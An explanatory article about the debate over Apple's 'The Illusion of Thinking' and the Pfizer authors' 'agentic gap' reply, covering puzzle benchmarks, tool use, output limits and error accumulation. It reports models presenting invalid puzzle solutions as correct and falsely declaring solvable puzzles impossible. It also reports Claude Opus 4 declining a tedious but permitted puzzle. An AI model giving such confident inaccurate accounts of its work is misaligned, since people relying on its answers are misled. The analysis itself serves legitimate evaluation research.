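# The "agentic gap" reply to Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

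## What did Apple's paper find?

The "agentic gap" is a term for the difference between what an AI language model can work out and what a text-only interface lets it carry out. Sheraz Khan, Subha Madhavan and Kannan Natarajan, three employees of the drug company Pfizer writing in a personal capacity, introduced it in June 2025 in a reply to Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Apple's paper, released earlier that month, reported that leading reasoning models failed completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles passed a certain size. Apple's researchers took the failure as evidence of a limit on reasoning, while the reply attributed it to a lack of tools.

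A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A large reasoning model (LRM) is a language model trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its answer. The tokens in that chain are called thinking tokens, and their number is a rough measure of the model's effort. Prominent examples of LRMs in early 2025 were OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1, and the thinking mode of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results below describe the models Apple tested, which newer models have since superseded.

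### Why puzzles?

Researchers mostly judged reasoning models by their scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Shojaee and colleagues objected that the questions may have leaked into the training data, in which case a high score would partly reflect memory. They also argued that an experimenter cannot make a benchmark question slightly harder while keeping everything else about it the same.

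"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models with and without thinking on mathematics problems, giving both the same total token budget and counting a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and their lead grew on the 2025 exam. The larger lead is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the newer questions were harder and extra reasoning helped, or that some of the older questions had leaked into training. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse, which suggests leakage.

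A puzzle's rules fit in the prompt, a program can check every move, and adding a disk or checker makes the task longer without changing its logic. Puzzles are weaker protection against leakage, because Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and Shojaee and colleagues think standard solutions to their puzzles are likely to appear in the training data.

### The four puzzles

In Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top, and the solver must move the whole stack to the third peg. The solver can move only the top disk of a peg, one at a time, and can't place it on a smaller disk. The other N − 1 disks must move to the spare peg before the largest can move to the third peg, and then they must move back on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The minimum for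 N disks is 2^N − 1, which is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The model had to write out every move as three numbers: the disk (1 is the smallest), the peg it leaves and the peg it lands on, with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2. The prompt showed a three-disk solution as an example. Without its brackets, the list runs:

```
1,0,2   2,0,1   1,2,1   3,0,2   1,1,0   2,1,2   1,0,2
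```

The first entry moves disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2, and the fourth moves the largest disk to its destination. An eight-disk answer is the same kind of list, with at least 255 entries, and one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong.

Checker Jumping uses a strip of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it may not move backward. The minimum is (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or 24 for four checkers of each colour. This is because each of the 2N checkers has to advance N + 1 squares, and every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps of two squares each. The remaining distance takes 2N slides, so the total is N^2 + 2N, which equals (N + 1)^2 − 1.

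In Blocks World, the solver must rearrange stacks of N blocks into a given target in as few moves as possible, moving only the top block of a stack. The number of moves needed grows roughly in proportion to N.

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot travel empty. On either bank and in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple set k = 2 for two or three pairs and k = 3 for more. Three pairs need 11 crossings.

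Some combinations of N and k have no solution. In Apple's terms, every N is solvable when k is at least 4, but with a smaller boat N can be at most 2k − 1, which is five pairs when k = 3. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) states this condition. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) proves the same limits for an older version of the puzzle, about jealous husbands and their wives, from about the year 800.

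Because of the safety rule, a three-seat boat can get at most five pairs across. Once there are agents on both banks, every actor must be beside their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. With three seats, a solver can at first send at most three actors and then their three agents, which puts three pairs on the far bank. One pair must then row back, since an actor or agent returning alone would break the rule, and two pairs remain across. Ferrying one pair over and one pair back makes no progress, so all the agents left on the near bank must cross together. The boat holds only three, so no more than three pairs can be left there. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one can return, so every round trip moves one more pair across and any number can cross. The first version of Apple's paper included three-seat puzzles with six or more pairs, which are impossible to solve.

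### How the test worked

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared matched pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They chose these models because they could inspect the thinking text, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's models. When they compared accuracy across reasoning models, they added OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

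The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at every size of every puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator played through each answer move by move, recorded the first illegal move and checked whether the final position matched the goal. In Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, a solution with more moves than necessary still counted as correct. The researchers deliberately did not let the models run code or use any other tool, because they wanted to study the reasoning and not merely obtain solutions.

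### Where accuracy collapsed

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on larger puzzles, though at somewhat larger sizes for the reasoning models. The same pattern appeared when Shojaee and colleagues gave the standard models more attempts to equalise the token budgets, so the reasoning models' advantage on medium-sized puzzles did not come only from using more tokens.

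"The Illusion of Thinking" uses "collapse" to mean that accuracy falls to near zero once a puzzle passes a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle. As Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out, Apple plotted its success rates without publishing the exact values, but the text gives the approximate sizes at which collapse occurred for three of the puzzles.

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Fewest moves at that size |
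|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | N = 7 to 9 | 127 to 511 |
| Checker Jumping | N = 4 | 24 |
| River Crossing | N = 3 | 11 |

On Tower of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. In Blocks World, it solved 44.1% of four-block puzzles, and its accuracy had collapsed by 30 blocks.

Solution length does not predict failure across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet it could not solve the 11-move River Crossing puzzle and typically went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing examples in training because such examples are scarce on the web. This explanation is plausible but untested. It also weakens the case for using puzzle size to measure difficulty, so they use size only to compare versions of the same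 puzzle.

On Tower of Hanoi, the models typically made their first illegal move early, around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. Some twelve-disk attempts failed before move 50, although the same models got past move 100 with ten disks. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are identical to the ten-disk solution, so a model applying one procedure consistently should do equally well on that stretch in both cases. Individual runs vary a good deal, so the comparison is only suggestive.

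The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size until close to the point where accuracy collapsed, then fell, even though most runs were well short of the token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a scaling limit, with models no longer using the computation available to them past a certain difficulty. Critics suggested that a model may instead cut its answer short because the full list of moves would be too long.

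The researchers also extracted the candidate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking text and ran each one through the simulators. On easy puzzles, the model tended to find a correct solution early and then keep exploring needlessly, which researchers call overthinking. In one published trace for two-disk Hanoi, it reached the correct three-move answer and then went over it repeatedly. On moderately hard puzzles, it found the correct solution late, after many wrong ones, and past the collapse it found none. In a River Crossing trace with only two pairs, the model rejected legal moves as violations, overlooked a real violation in its third move, and presented the result as correct.

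### Supplying the algorithm

A model can fail at a puzzle because it does not find the method or because it makes mistakes carrying the method out. To separate the two, Shojaee and colleagues put the method into the prompt. For Tower of Hanoi, they gave pseudocode for the standard recursive procedure, which moves N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the N − 1 disks onto it. The model only had to follow the steps and record the moves. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size.

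One objection is that the models had already learned this famous procedure, so the prompt gave them no new information. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and needs far fewer moves, and again found no meaningful gain. This second test is less clean because its pseudocode describes a backtracking search, which tries each legal move in turn and retreats from dead ends. A model following it still has to explore a lot, whereas the Hanoi prompt leaves nothing to explore.

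The Hanoi result is good evidence that these models had trouble executing a method on that puzzle rather than finding one. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because someone who understands the procedure perfectly may still slip when writing out hundreds of moves by hand. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a slip counts as a failure of reasoning.

### Conclusions and revisions

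Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning." Though hedged, this claim extends well beyond the four puzzles they tested, and their limitations section is more modest. They acknowledge there that the puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning tasks and may not represent real-world or knowledge-heavy problems. In most experiments, they could access the models only through the makers' interfaces and could not examine the internal workings. Exact simulators also require problems in which a program can check every step, and much practical reasoning is not like that.

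The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For that version, the researchers removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They maintained that the River Crossing finding still held because most models already failed at three pairs. They also compared two more models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and responded in an appendix to critics of the output limits, random sampling and ban on tools.

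The central findings stayed the same in the conference version, though some of the wording became milder. The abstract that Shojaee and colleagues posted on Apple's website ends by raising "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities"; the conference version omits "crucial" and "true".

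## What did Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan argue, and what did they test?

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) praise the design of Apple's puzzle tests but dispute Apple's interpretation of the collapse.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Models fail even when the prompt contains the algorithm, so their bottleneck is execution and not finding a method.
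2. Apple's test did not let the models write and run code, which would have handled the execution.
3. Models that can run code solve puzzles that they fail without it.
4. The collapse therefore measures the limits of a text-only interface, not the models' ability to reason.

Tower of Hanoi illustrates the complaint most clearly. A ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves, but a program of a few lines can print them all. Khan and colleagues compare a model in Apple's test to a "human simulator" copying out every step, and say that a "problem solver" would naturally hand such work to a tool. In their phrase "agentic gap", "agentic" describes an AI system that can use tools and respond to the results.

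Shojaee and colleagues accept much of this argument but reject its conclusion, because they count executing logical steps as part of reasoning. They also concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps, and they agree that tools raise models' scores, but they excluded tools on purpose. In their view, a model that cannot follow the Hanoi procedure for 255 moves has failed at reasoning, regardless of what it could do with a programming language.

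The argument is weaker for River Crossing, the only puzzle in Khan and colleagues' own experiment. The evidence that execution is the bottleneck comes from Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the two puzzles for which Apple's researchers supplied an algorithm. In River Crossing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four crossings, too early for the burden of writing out a long answer to be the cause. The model may not have found a workable plan, in which case a code tool would help it find a solution as well as carry one out.

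### The experiment

Khan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, the small reasoning model o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o. They first gave o4-mini River Crossing puzzles of several sizes without tools. It found no valid solution to any non-trivial puzzle, such as the one with five pairs and a three-seat boat (N = 5, k = 3). In some runs it confidently declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible".

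Khan and colleagues think that o4-mini failed to search all the possibilities and took this as proof that no solution exists. They compare the behavior to learned helplessness, in which animals and people stop trying after repeated failures they could not control. But a false claim of impossibility fits their thesis poorly, because it looks more like a reasoning error than a slip in writing out a known solution.

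They then gave both models a code tool that ran Python, a common programming language.

| Puzzle | o4-mini, text only | o4-mini with Python | GPT-4o with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 2, k = 2 | No specific result | Solved | Solved |
| N = 3, k = 3 | No specific result | Solved | Solved |
| N = 4, k = 3 | No specific result | Solved | Solved |
| N = 5, k = 3 | Failed | Solved | Solved |
| N = 20, k = 4 | No specific result | Solved after changing its plan | Gave an invalid solution |

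The three-pair puzzle was easier than Apple's because its boat had three seats instead of two, so three pairs could cross in five trips instead of 11. The other small puzzles used the same boat sizes as Apple's.

Both models typically solved the small puzzles by breadth-first search. A breadth-first program starts with everyone on the left bank and lists every safe arrangement that one crossing can produce. It then does the same from each of those arrangements for a second crossing, then a third, and so on, skipping any arrangement it has already listed. When everyone first appears on the right bank, the program traces the crossings back to the start. This solution is as short as possible, because the program has already tried all the shorter routes. If it runs out of new arrangements first, the puzzle is impossible.

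The search is small for five pairs. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that N pairs have 2^(2N + 1) arrangements, safe or unsafe, because each of the 2N people and the boat can be on either bank. For five pairs this is 2^11, or 2,048, which a computer can check almost instantly. Spahn and Zeilberger (2022), in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, wrote a program for a close relative of River Crossing, in which cannibals may not outnumber missionaries on either bank. It found all four shortest solutions for three missionaries and three cannibals in 0.04 seconds.

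In these runs, the model had to recognise a search problem and write the rules correctly as code. The program then found the crossings. Writing a correct program is an achievement for the model, but it is a different task from working out the crossings itself.

Twenty pairs give 2^41 arrangements, about 2.2 trillion, and GPT-4o correctly ruled out searching them all as infeasible. Instead, it used Python to turn a plausible but wrong pattern into a full list of crossings, and presented the list as the solution. It did not detect that the list broke the rules. Khan and colleagues found the error with their own simulator.

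The first method o4-mini tried was also wrong. A Python simulation of the crossings showed that the method failed, so o4-mini switched to what Khan and colleagues call a "paired-couples" algorithm. It checked the new method in the simulation before giving its final list, which was correct.

### First- and second-order agency

Khan and colleagues use the contrast to define two levels of agency. First-order agency is the ability to carry out a plan with tools, as GPT-4o did. Second-order agency is the ability to also evaluate the plan and replace it when it is wrong, as o4-mini did. They liken the two levels to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive "System 1" and slow, deliberate "System 2". They also compare GPT-4o's behaviour to the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a familiar method when a better one is available.

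The distinction is useful even without the psychology. A model that runs code but never checks the result can produce a long, tidy and wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues point out that such a model might carry out a harmful plan just as confidently. But one conversation can't easily show whether a model has a stable ability to check its results or just happened to check them that time. The two models also differ in many ways besides reasoning training, so the experiment cannot show that this training caused the difference in their behavior.

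GPT-4o's failure also limits what the agentic gap can explain, since the model had the code tool and still failed because its plan was wrong. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that tools alone are not enough. The failure suggests that how much a tool helps depends on how well the model reasons about using it. It does not refute their claim about reasoning models, because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

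### How strong is the evidence?

As evidence, Khan and colleagues cite three shared ChatGPT conversations and a software record in a public archive. The conversations show, respectively, o4-mini without tools, o4-mini with Python, and GPT-4o with Python. Khan and colleagues report no success rates and do not say how many attempts they made, but they criticise Apple's researchers for omitting confidence intervals.

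A single success shows that a model can solve a puzzle with Python, but a few failures are much weaker evidence that it can't solve it without Python, because it might succeed on the next try. Python may have raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to nearly 100%, or from 20% to 60%, and the conversations don't show which. Apple's researchers did not test o4-mini or GPT-4o, so the experiment also doesn't show how the models Apple tested would have done with tools.

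The fair comparison is N = 5, k = 3, where the same model faced the same puzzle with and without Python. It failed without the tool and succeeded with it, which is what the argument predicts. The puzzle is also one that Apple used, and it is hard for its size. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips, but the plan has to change several times on the way:

- **Trips 1 to 4** leave three actors on the far bank.
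- **Trip 5** takes their three agents over.
- **Trip 6** brings one complete pair back.
- **Trip 7** takes over the three agents who are now on the near bank.
- **Trips 8 to 11** use actors to row back and fetch the remaining actors.

A solver who sends the wrong people on trip 5 or 6 gets stuck. A program tries all the alternatives, while a model working in text has to keep track of them itself.

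### Why twenty pairs are easier than five

Khan and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that with tools the model mastered puzzles "far beyond the reasoning cliff". This rests on the twenty-pair puzzle, which is larger but much easier. With a four-seat boat, the solver can repeat one simple pattern until everyone is across:

```
Trip 1     pairs 1 and 2 cross
Trip 2     pair 1 returns
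Trip 3     pairs 1 and 3 cross
Trip 4     pair 1 returns
...
Trip 37    pairs 1 and 20 cross
```

Every actor is always beside their own agent, so everyone is safe. After N − 2 round trips, only two pairs remain on the near bank. They cross together, which makes 2(N − 2) + 1 = 2N − 3 trips in total, or 37 for twenty pairs.

Spahn and Zeilberger describe the same method for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, and prove that no solution is shorter when there are at least seven of each. Any valid River Crossing solution also obeys the missionaries-and-cannibals rule, so 37 trips is the minimum for River Crossing too. The answer contains 112 names, which a model can easily write out without a tool.

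The figure of 2.2 trillion arrangements exaggerates the difficulty because it counts every person separately. The pairs are interchangeable, so a program only needs to track how many actors and agents are on each bank. The coursework solutions in the University of Nottingham's *River Crossing* (2012) explain, for an equivalent puzzle, that a safe left bank has no agents, all the agents, or equal numbers of agents and actors. Each case allows N + 1 combinations, but two combinations are each counted twice, so the total is 3N + 1. Including the boat's position doubles this to 6N + 2. This gives 26 arrangements for four pairs, which matches Efimova's count for missionaries and cannibals, and only 122 for twenty.

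GPT-4o's claim that a naive search was infeasible was therefore correct, but it found neither the smaller search nor the simple repeating pattern. The twenty-pair puzzle mainly tests whether a model can find a shortcut, which is worth testing but has little to do with executing long solutions.

In criticizing Apple's paper, Khan and colleagues themselves warn against using N as a uniform scale of difficulty. They also call River Crossing PSPACE-complete, which would mean that computer scientists expect no efficient general method for solving it. That label does not fit this version, where each extra pair adds only six arrangements to search. Shojaee and colleagues similarly say in their revised paper that a four-seat boat changes the puzzle's structure so much that the puzzle becomes less suitable for testing planning.

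Dellibarda Varela and colleagues provide direct evidence that the larger puzzle is easier. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solvable River Crossing puzzles with 2 to 100 pairs, without a code tool, and ran each one ten times. The model reliably solved N = 100, k = 4, which takes 197 trips using the repeating pattern. It did worst at N = 5, k = 3, where it also used the most tokens. The next hardest was N = 4, k = 3.

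Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan suggest that getting five pairs across is hard because very few solutions exist and each one requires precise planning. This is plausible, though part of their explanation compares five pairs with larger groups that cannot cross in a three-seat boat. The comparison with the four-seat boat does not depend on that mistake.

Gemini is a different model, so its success does not prove that o4-mini could have solved the twenty-pair puzzle without Python. But Khan and colleagues report no specific text-only attempt at that puzzle, so they have not shown that o4-mini needed Python there, and the claim of success "far beyond" the cliff is unsupported. The experiment supports the narrower claim that Python helped o4-mini solve a five-pair puzzle it had failed in text.

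The Gemini results also suggest that the interface doesn't explain the whole collapse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-seat boat, while the models in Apple's study mostly failed once a two-seat boat had to carry three pairs. Gemini had no code tool either, so at least part of the difference must come from the models.

### Testing with and without tools

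Khan and colleagues propose testing every reasoning model in two modes. The first is Apple's text-only condition, which they consider a useful measure of how brittle a model is when it must write every step itself. In the second, the model would have a standard set of tools, including a code interpreter and a scratchpad that keeps notes throughout the task. They also want tests of whether models detect errors, change strategy and judge their own uncertainty. Finally, they ask whether training could give second-order agency to models that lack it.

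This proposal would fix the main weakness of their own experiment if researchers ran the same model on the same puzzles many times, with and without a code interpreter. The difference in success rates would measure the agentic gap for that model and task. It would not show why the tool helped, since a model can use a code interpreter to find a solution, write it out or check it. Researchers would have to read the model's programs to see how it used the tool.

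Later papers have adopted some of the reply's vocabulary. *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (Guasch and Valdez, 2025) cites the reply and uses "second-order agency" to describe an AI agent that corrects its own plans in a strategy game. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) uses "agentic gap" for the difference between a model's scores when it answers directly and when it can work iteratively and check its progress.

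## Do output limits, impossible puzzles or accumulated errors explain the collapse?

Khan and colleagues also offered explanations for the collapse that do not depend on tools. A long answer may not fit within a model's output limit, and small errors add up over hundreds of moves. Other critics pointed out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Much of this criticism spread through a paper that its human author meant as a joke.

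### A joke that went viral

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) replied to Apple within days. "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Lawsen later called the paper "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). A researcher had told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about the same quality. He told readers that watching the paper go viral was "kind of scary" (The Decoder). Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the paper an error-ridden hoax that people were still sharing as a serious rebuttal.

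Lawsen corrected some of the errors in a second version, which Khan and colleagues cite to support their own objections. The paper's origin does not determine whether its arguments are right. Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation group METR, made two of those arguments in earnest at about the same time, in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*.

Opus and Lawsen report one experiment, in which they asked four models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution to 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but give no accuracy figures and say in a footnote that they ran too few trials for a strong statistical result. They describe the models as the ones Apple tested, but only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study. The others were Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5.

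In their reply, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", Pro and Dantas object that writing an algorithm is a different ability from carrying it out step by step. They accept that token limits and unsolvable puzzles undermine Apple's most severe claims, but think the models have a real weakness in carrying out long procedures exactly. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* reprints the abstract.

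Their objection is sound. Apple's researchers had already put the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed to follow it. The Lua test confirms that models know the algorithm, which nobody disputed, but it is weak evidence that they can devise one, because the Hanoi program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks.

### Output limits

Apple capped the Claude and DeepSeek models at 64,000 tokens per response. In the first version of their paper, Opus and Lawsen assumed that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, so the length of its answer grew with the square of the number of moves. At five tokens per move, an eight-disk answer would take about 325,000 tokens. But DeepSeek-R1 solved some eight-disk puzzles within its 64,000-token limit, so the assumption must be wrong. The second version allows about 10 tokens per move, so a single list of moves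 fits within the limit for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910).

Khan and colleagues estimate eight tokens per move, counting the brackets, numbers and commas. Thirteen disks take 8,191 moves, or 65,528 tokens, which is just over the output limit. They call a collapse around this size "mathematically inevitable" and say it matches Apple's results, but accuracy in those results collapsed at seven to nine disks. Listing the moves for eight disks takes 2,040 tokens, about 3% of the limit.

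They add that thinking uses part of the token budget, by their reading 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately complex puzzles. Even after 20,000 tokens of thinking, a model would have room for a 12-disk list of moves. Apple's prompt also told models to include the full list of moves whenever they explored a solution while thinking. Writing a 12-disk list twice would exceed the limit, but a model could write an eight-disk list 31 times.

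Shojaee and colleagues make the same point about size, and add that with eight disks the first error typically comes around move 40 of 255. By then the model has written only about 320 tokens of its list. Running out of space cuts off the end of an answer, so it cannot cause an illegal move near the beginning. The objection about output limits does hold for the largest puzzles in Apple's first version. A 15-disk list would take about 262,000 tokens, so those failures are not evidence about reasoning, and the revised paper omits them.

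Long outputs could also cause errors before a model reaches the limit. Khan and colleagues suggest that models lose track of earlier information as the text grows. This could lead to illegal moves in puzzles like River Crossing, where a solver must remember who is on each bank. Neither they nor Apple's researchers tested this. If it is right, these errors come from the models' memory rather than a cap the experimenters set.

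### Did the models give up?

Opus and Lawsen also argue that models choose to stop early. They cite a Twitter user, @scaling01, who reran the Hanoi test. In one answer, the model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

Output limits can explain incomplete answers, but Apple's simulator also found illegal moves, and a model that stops after 40 correct moves has not made one. Shojaee and colleagues also kept only answers in the requested format, which should have excluded outright refusals.

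Chan's replication supports a better version of the explanation. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then produce a wrong list of moves without working it out. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try, calling the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". Chan considers this good judgment because a person would also write a program instead of working out the moves by hand.

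If a model stops reasoning but writes a list of moves anyway, its thinking tokens will fall and its errors will come early, and Apple observed both. But giving up can't be the whole explanation. Apple's researchers found almost no correct solutions in Claude's thinking text from eight disks upward, one disk fewer than when Chan saw the model give up. Models also failed at 11-move River Crossing and 24-move Checker Jumping, which are too short to abandon as tedious.

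Khan and colleagues suggest that models may have learned a basic form of what people do when a task looks hopeless, which is to reduce their effort. Someone asked to plan thousands of Hanoi moves mentally, for example, would sensibly stop trying. The comparison fits Claude's remarks about length, but eight-disk Hanoi is not hopeless for a model that knows the procedure and has most of its token budget left. People who give up also don't usually submit a full page of wrong moves. Khan and colleagues criticise Apple for not testing people, but report no human results on these puzzles either.

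A researcher could test the explanation by asking for only a few moves at a time, so that no single response looks too long to attempt. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran such an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Impossible puzzles

The criticism of River Crossing is correct. The first version of Apple's paper counted as failures the models' answers to unsolvable puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. Opus and Lawsen compare this to penalizing a program for correctly reporting that a problem has no solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limits for two- and three-seat boats, and solutions for every four-seat puzzle tested, up to ten pairs.

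Opus and Lawsen go further and claim that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but they don't quote any answer in which a model did this. Such an answer would also be weak evidence of understanding, because o4-mini called solvable puzzles impossible in Khan and colleagues' tests.

Shojaee and colleagues drop these puzzles from their revised paper because a four-seat boat changes the puzzle's structure, but they do not plainly acknowledge that the original versions had no solution. Their main defence is that most models already failed at three pairs.

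That defence succeeds. The error invalidates Apple's data for six or more pairs, and any conclusion from that data about how much effort models put into those puzzles, but it cannot explain failures at three, four or five pairs. It also does not affect the other three puzzles.

### Accumulated errors

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and that one error ruins the answer. Its chance of completing m moves is then p multiplied by itself m times, or p^m. Khan and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 99.99% of the time on 13-disk Hanoi:

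```
0.9999^8191 ≈ 0.44
```

A model that makes only one error in 10,000 moves would still fail more often than not on a long enough puzzle. Opus and Lawsen present the same calculation for tokens, but dismiss it because they think models can notice their limitations and adapt.

The formula also gives p from a measured success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, so p is the 255th root of 0.182, or about 0.993, which means one error in roughly 150 moves. With only about 25 answers, the true success rate could plausibly be from 8% to 37%, which would put p between 0.990 and 0.996. The table gives the success rates that a constant p would produce at other sizes.

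| Disks | Moves | p = 0.9933 (DeepSeek-R1) | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | About 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

The middle column looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a chance of success that declines gradually with each move drops steeply when plotted against the number of disks. At nine disks, the expected success rate is so low that 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time.

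Small improvements in p let a model complete much longer solutions before its accuracy collapses. At 0.9933 a model has an even chance of completing about 100 moves, at 0.999 about 700, and at 0.9999 about 7,000. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about long tasks in general.

With a constant p, errors would also come early. At DeepSeek-R1's rate, half of all attempts at a long list would go wrong by about move 104, close to the roughly 100 that Apple reports for ten disks. The prediction is less accurate for eight disks, where the typical failed attempt would go wrong around move 79, later than Apple's 40 or 50. So the early errors that rule out the output limit are roughly what accumulated errors would produce.

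The early failures with twelve disks are harder to explain. If p, the chance of getting each move right, is constant, first errors should follow the same pattern with ten disks as with twelve. Yet some twelve-disk attempts failed before move 50, while ten-disk attempts got past move 100. Individual runs could differ this much by luck. At R1's error rate, about 28% of attempts would fail before move 50 and 51% would get past move 100. A consistent difference over many runs would mean that p falls as the puzzle grows, as one would expect if models reason less carefully about puzzles that look too long.

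*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner test that varies only the length of the answer. Models had to write the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks were randomly relabelled, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning. The fit is evidence that errors accumulate, but it can't show what kind of mistakes they were.

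*LEAD* (2026) found that o4-mini's errors on Checker Jumping came mainly from carrying out moves incorrectly, often because it miscopied a long row of checkers of the same colour. On Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, its errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move. The Hanoi errors therefore look more like failures to follow the procedure than copying mistakes.

Accumulated errors don't explain the River Crossing results well. With p at 0.9933, a model would complete 11 crossings 93% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four crossings, which suggests an error rate nearer one in four. At that rate, it would complete all 11 only about 4% of the time. The formula can describe such failures, but it doesn't explain why the error rate would be dozens of times higher than on Tower of Hanoi.

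### Does removing randomness help?

Some critics blamed the collapse on randomness in how models choose words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so over a long answer it will occasionally draw a bad one. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.

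Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. On Tower of Hanoi, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, one size earlier than with sampling. On Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks, though with sampling it had solved 44.1% of four-block puzzles. They concluded that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse, and the evidence supports this for DeepSeek-R1.

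The test does not rule out a steady error rate, though. The most probable token can be wrong, and a model that always picks it will always make that error. If such errors occur in about one move in 150, long answers will fail as they do with random sampling, and p^m will still roughly describe how quickly accuracy falls.

Temperature zero also makes repeated attempts less informative, because in principle the model gives the same answer to the same prompt, and each size of Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position. Twenty-five attempts at the eight-disk puzzle therefore provide little more information than one. Since R1 failed about 82% of the time with sampling, a single fixed answer would probably be wrong too.

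### Is the number of moves a good measure of difficulty?

Opus and Lawsen object that Apple measures complexity by the minimum number of moves, which reflects a solution's length rather than its difficulty. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each follows from a simple rule. The smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each turn in between allows only one legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A solver has to look ahead in River Crossing, even though the solution takes few moves.

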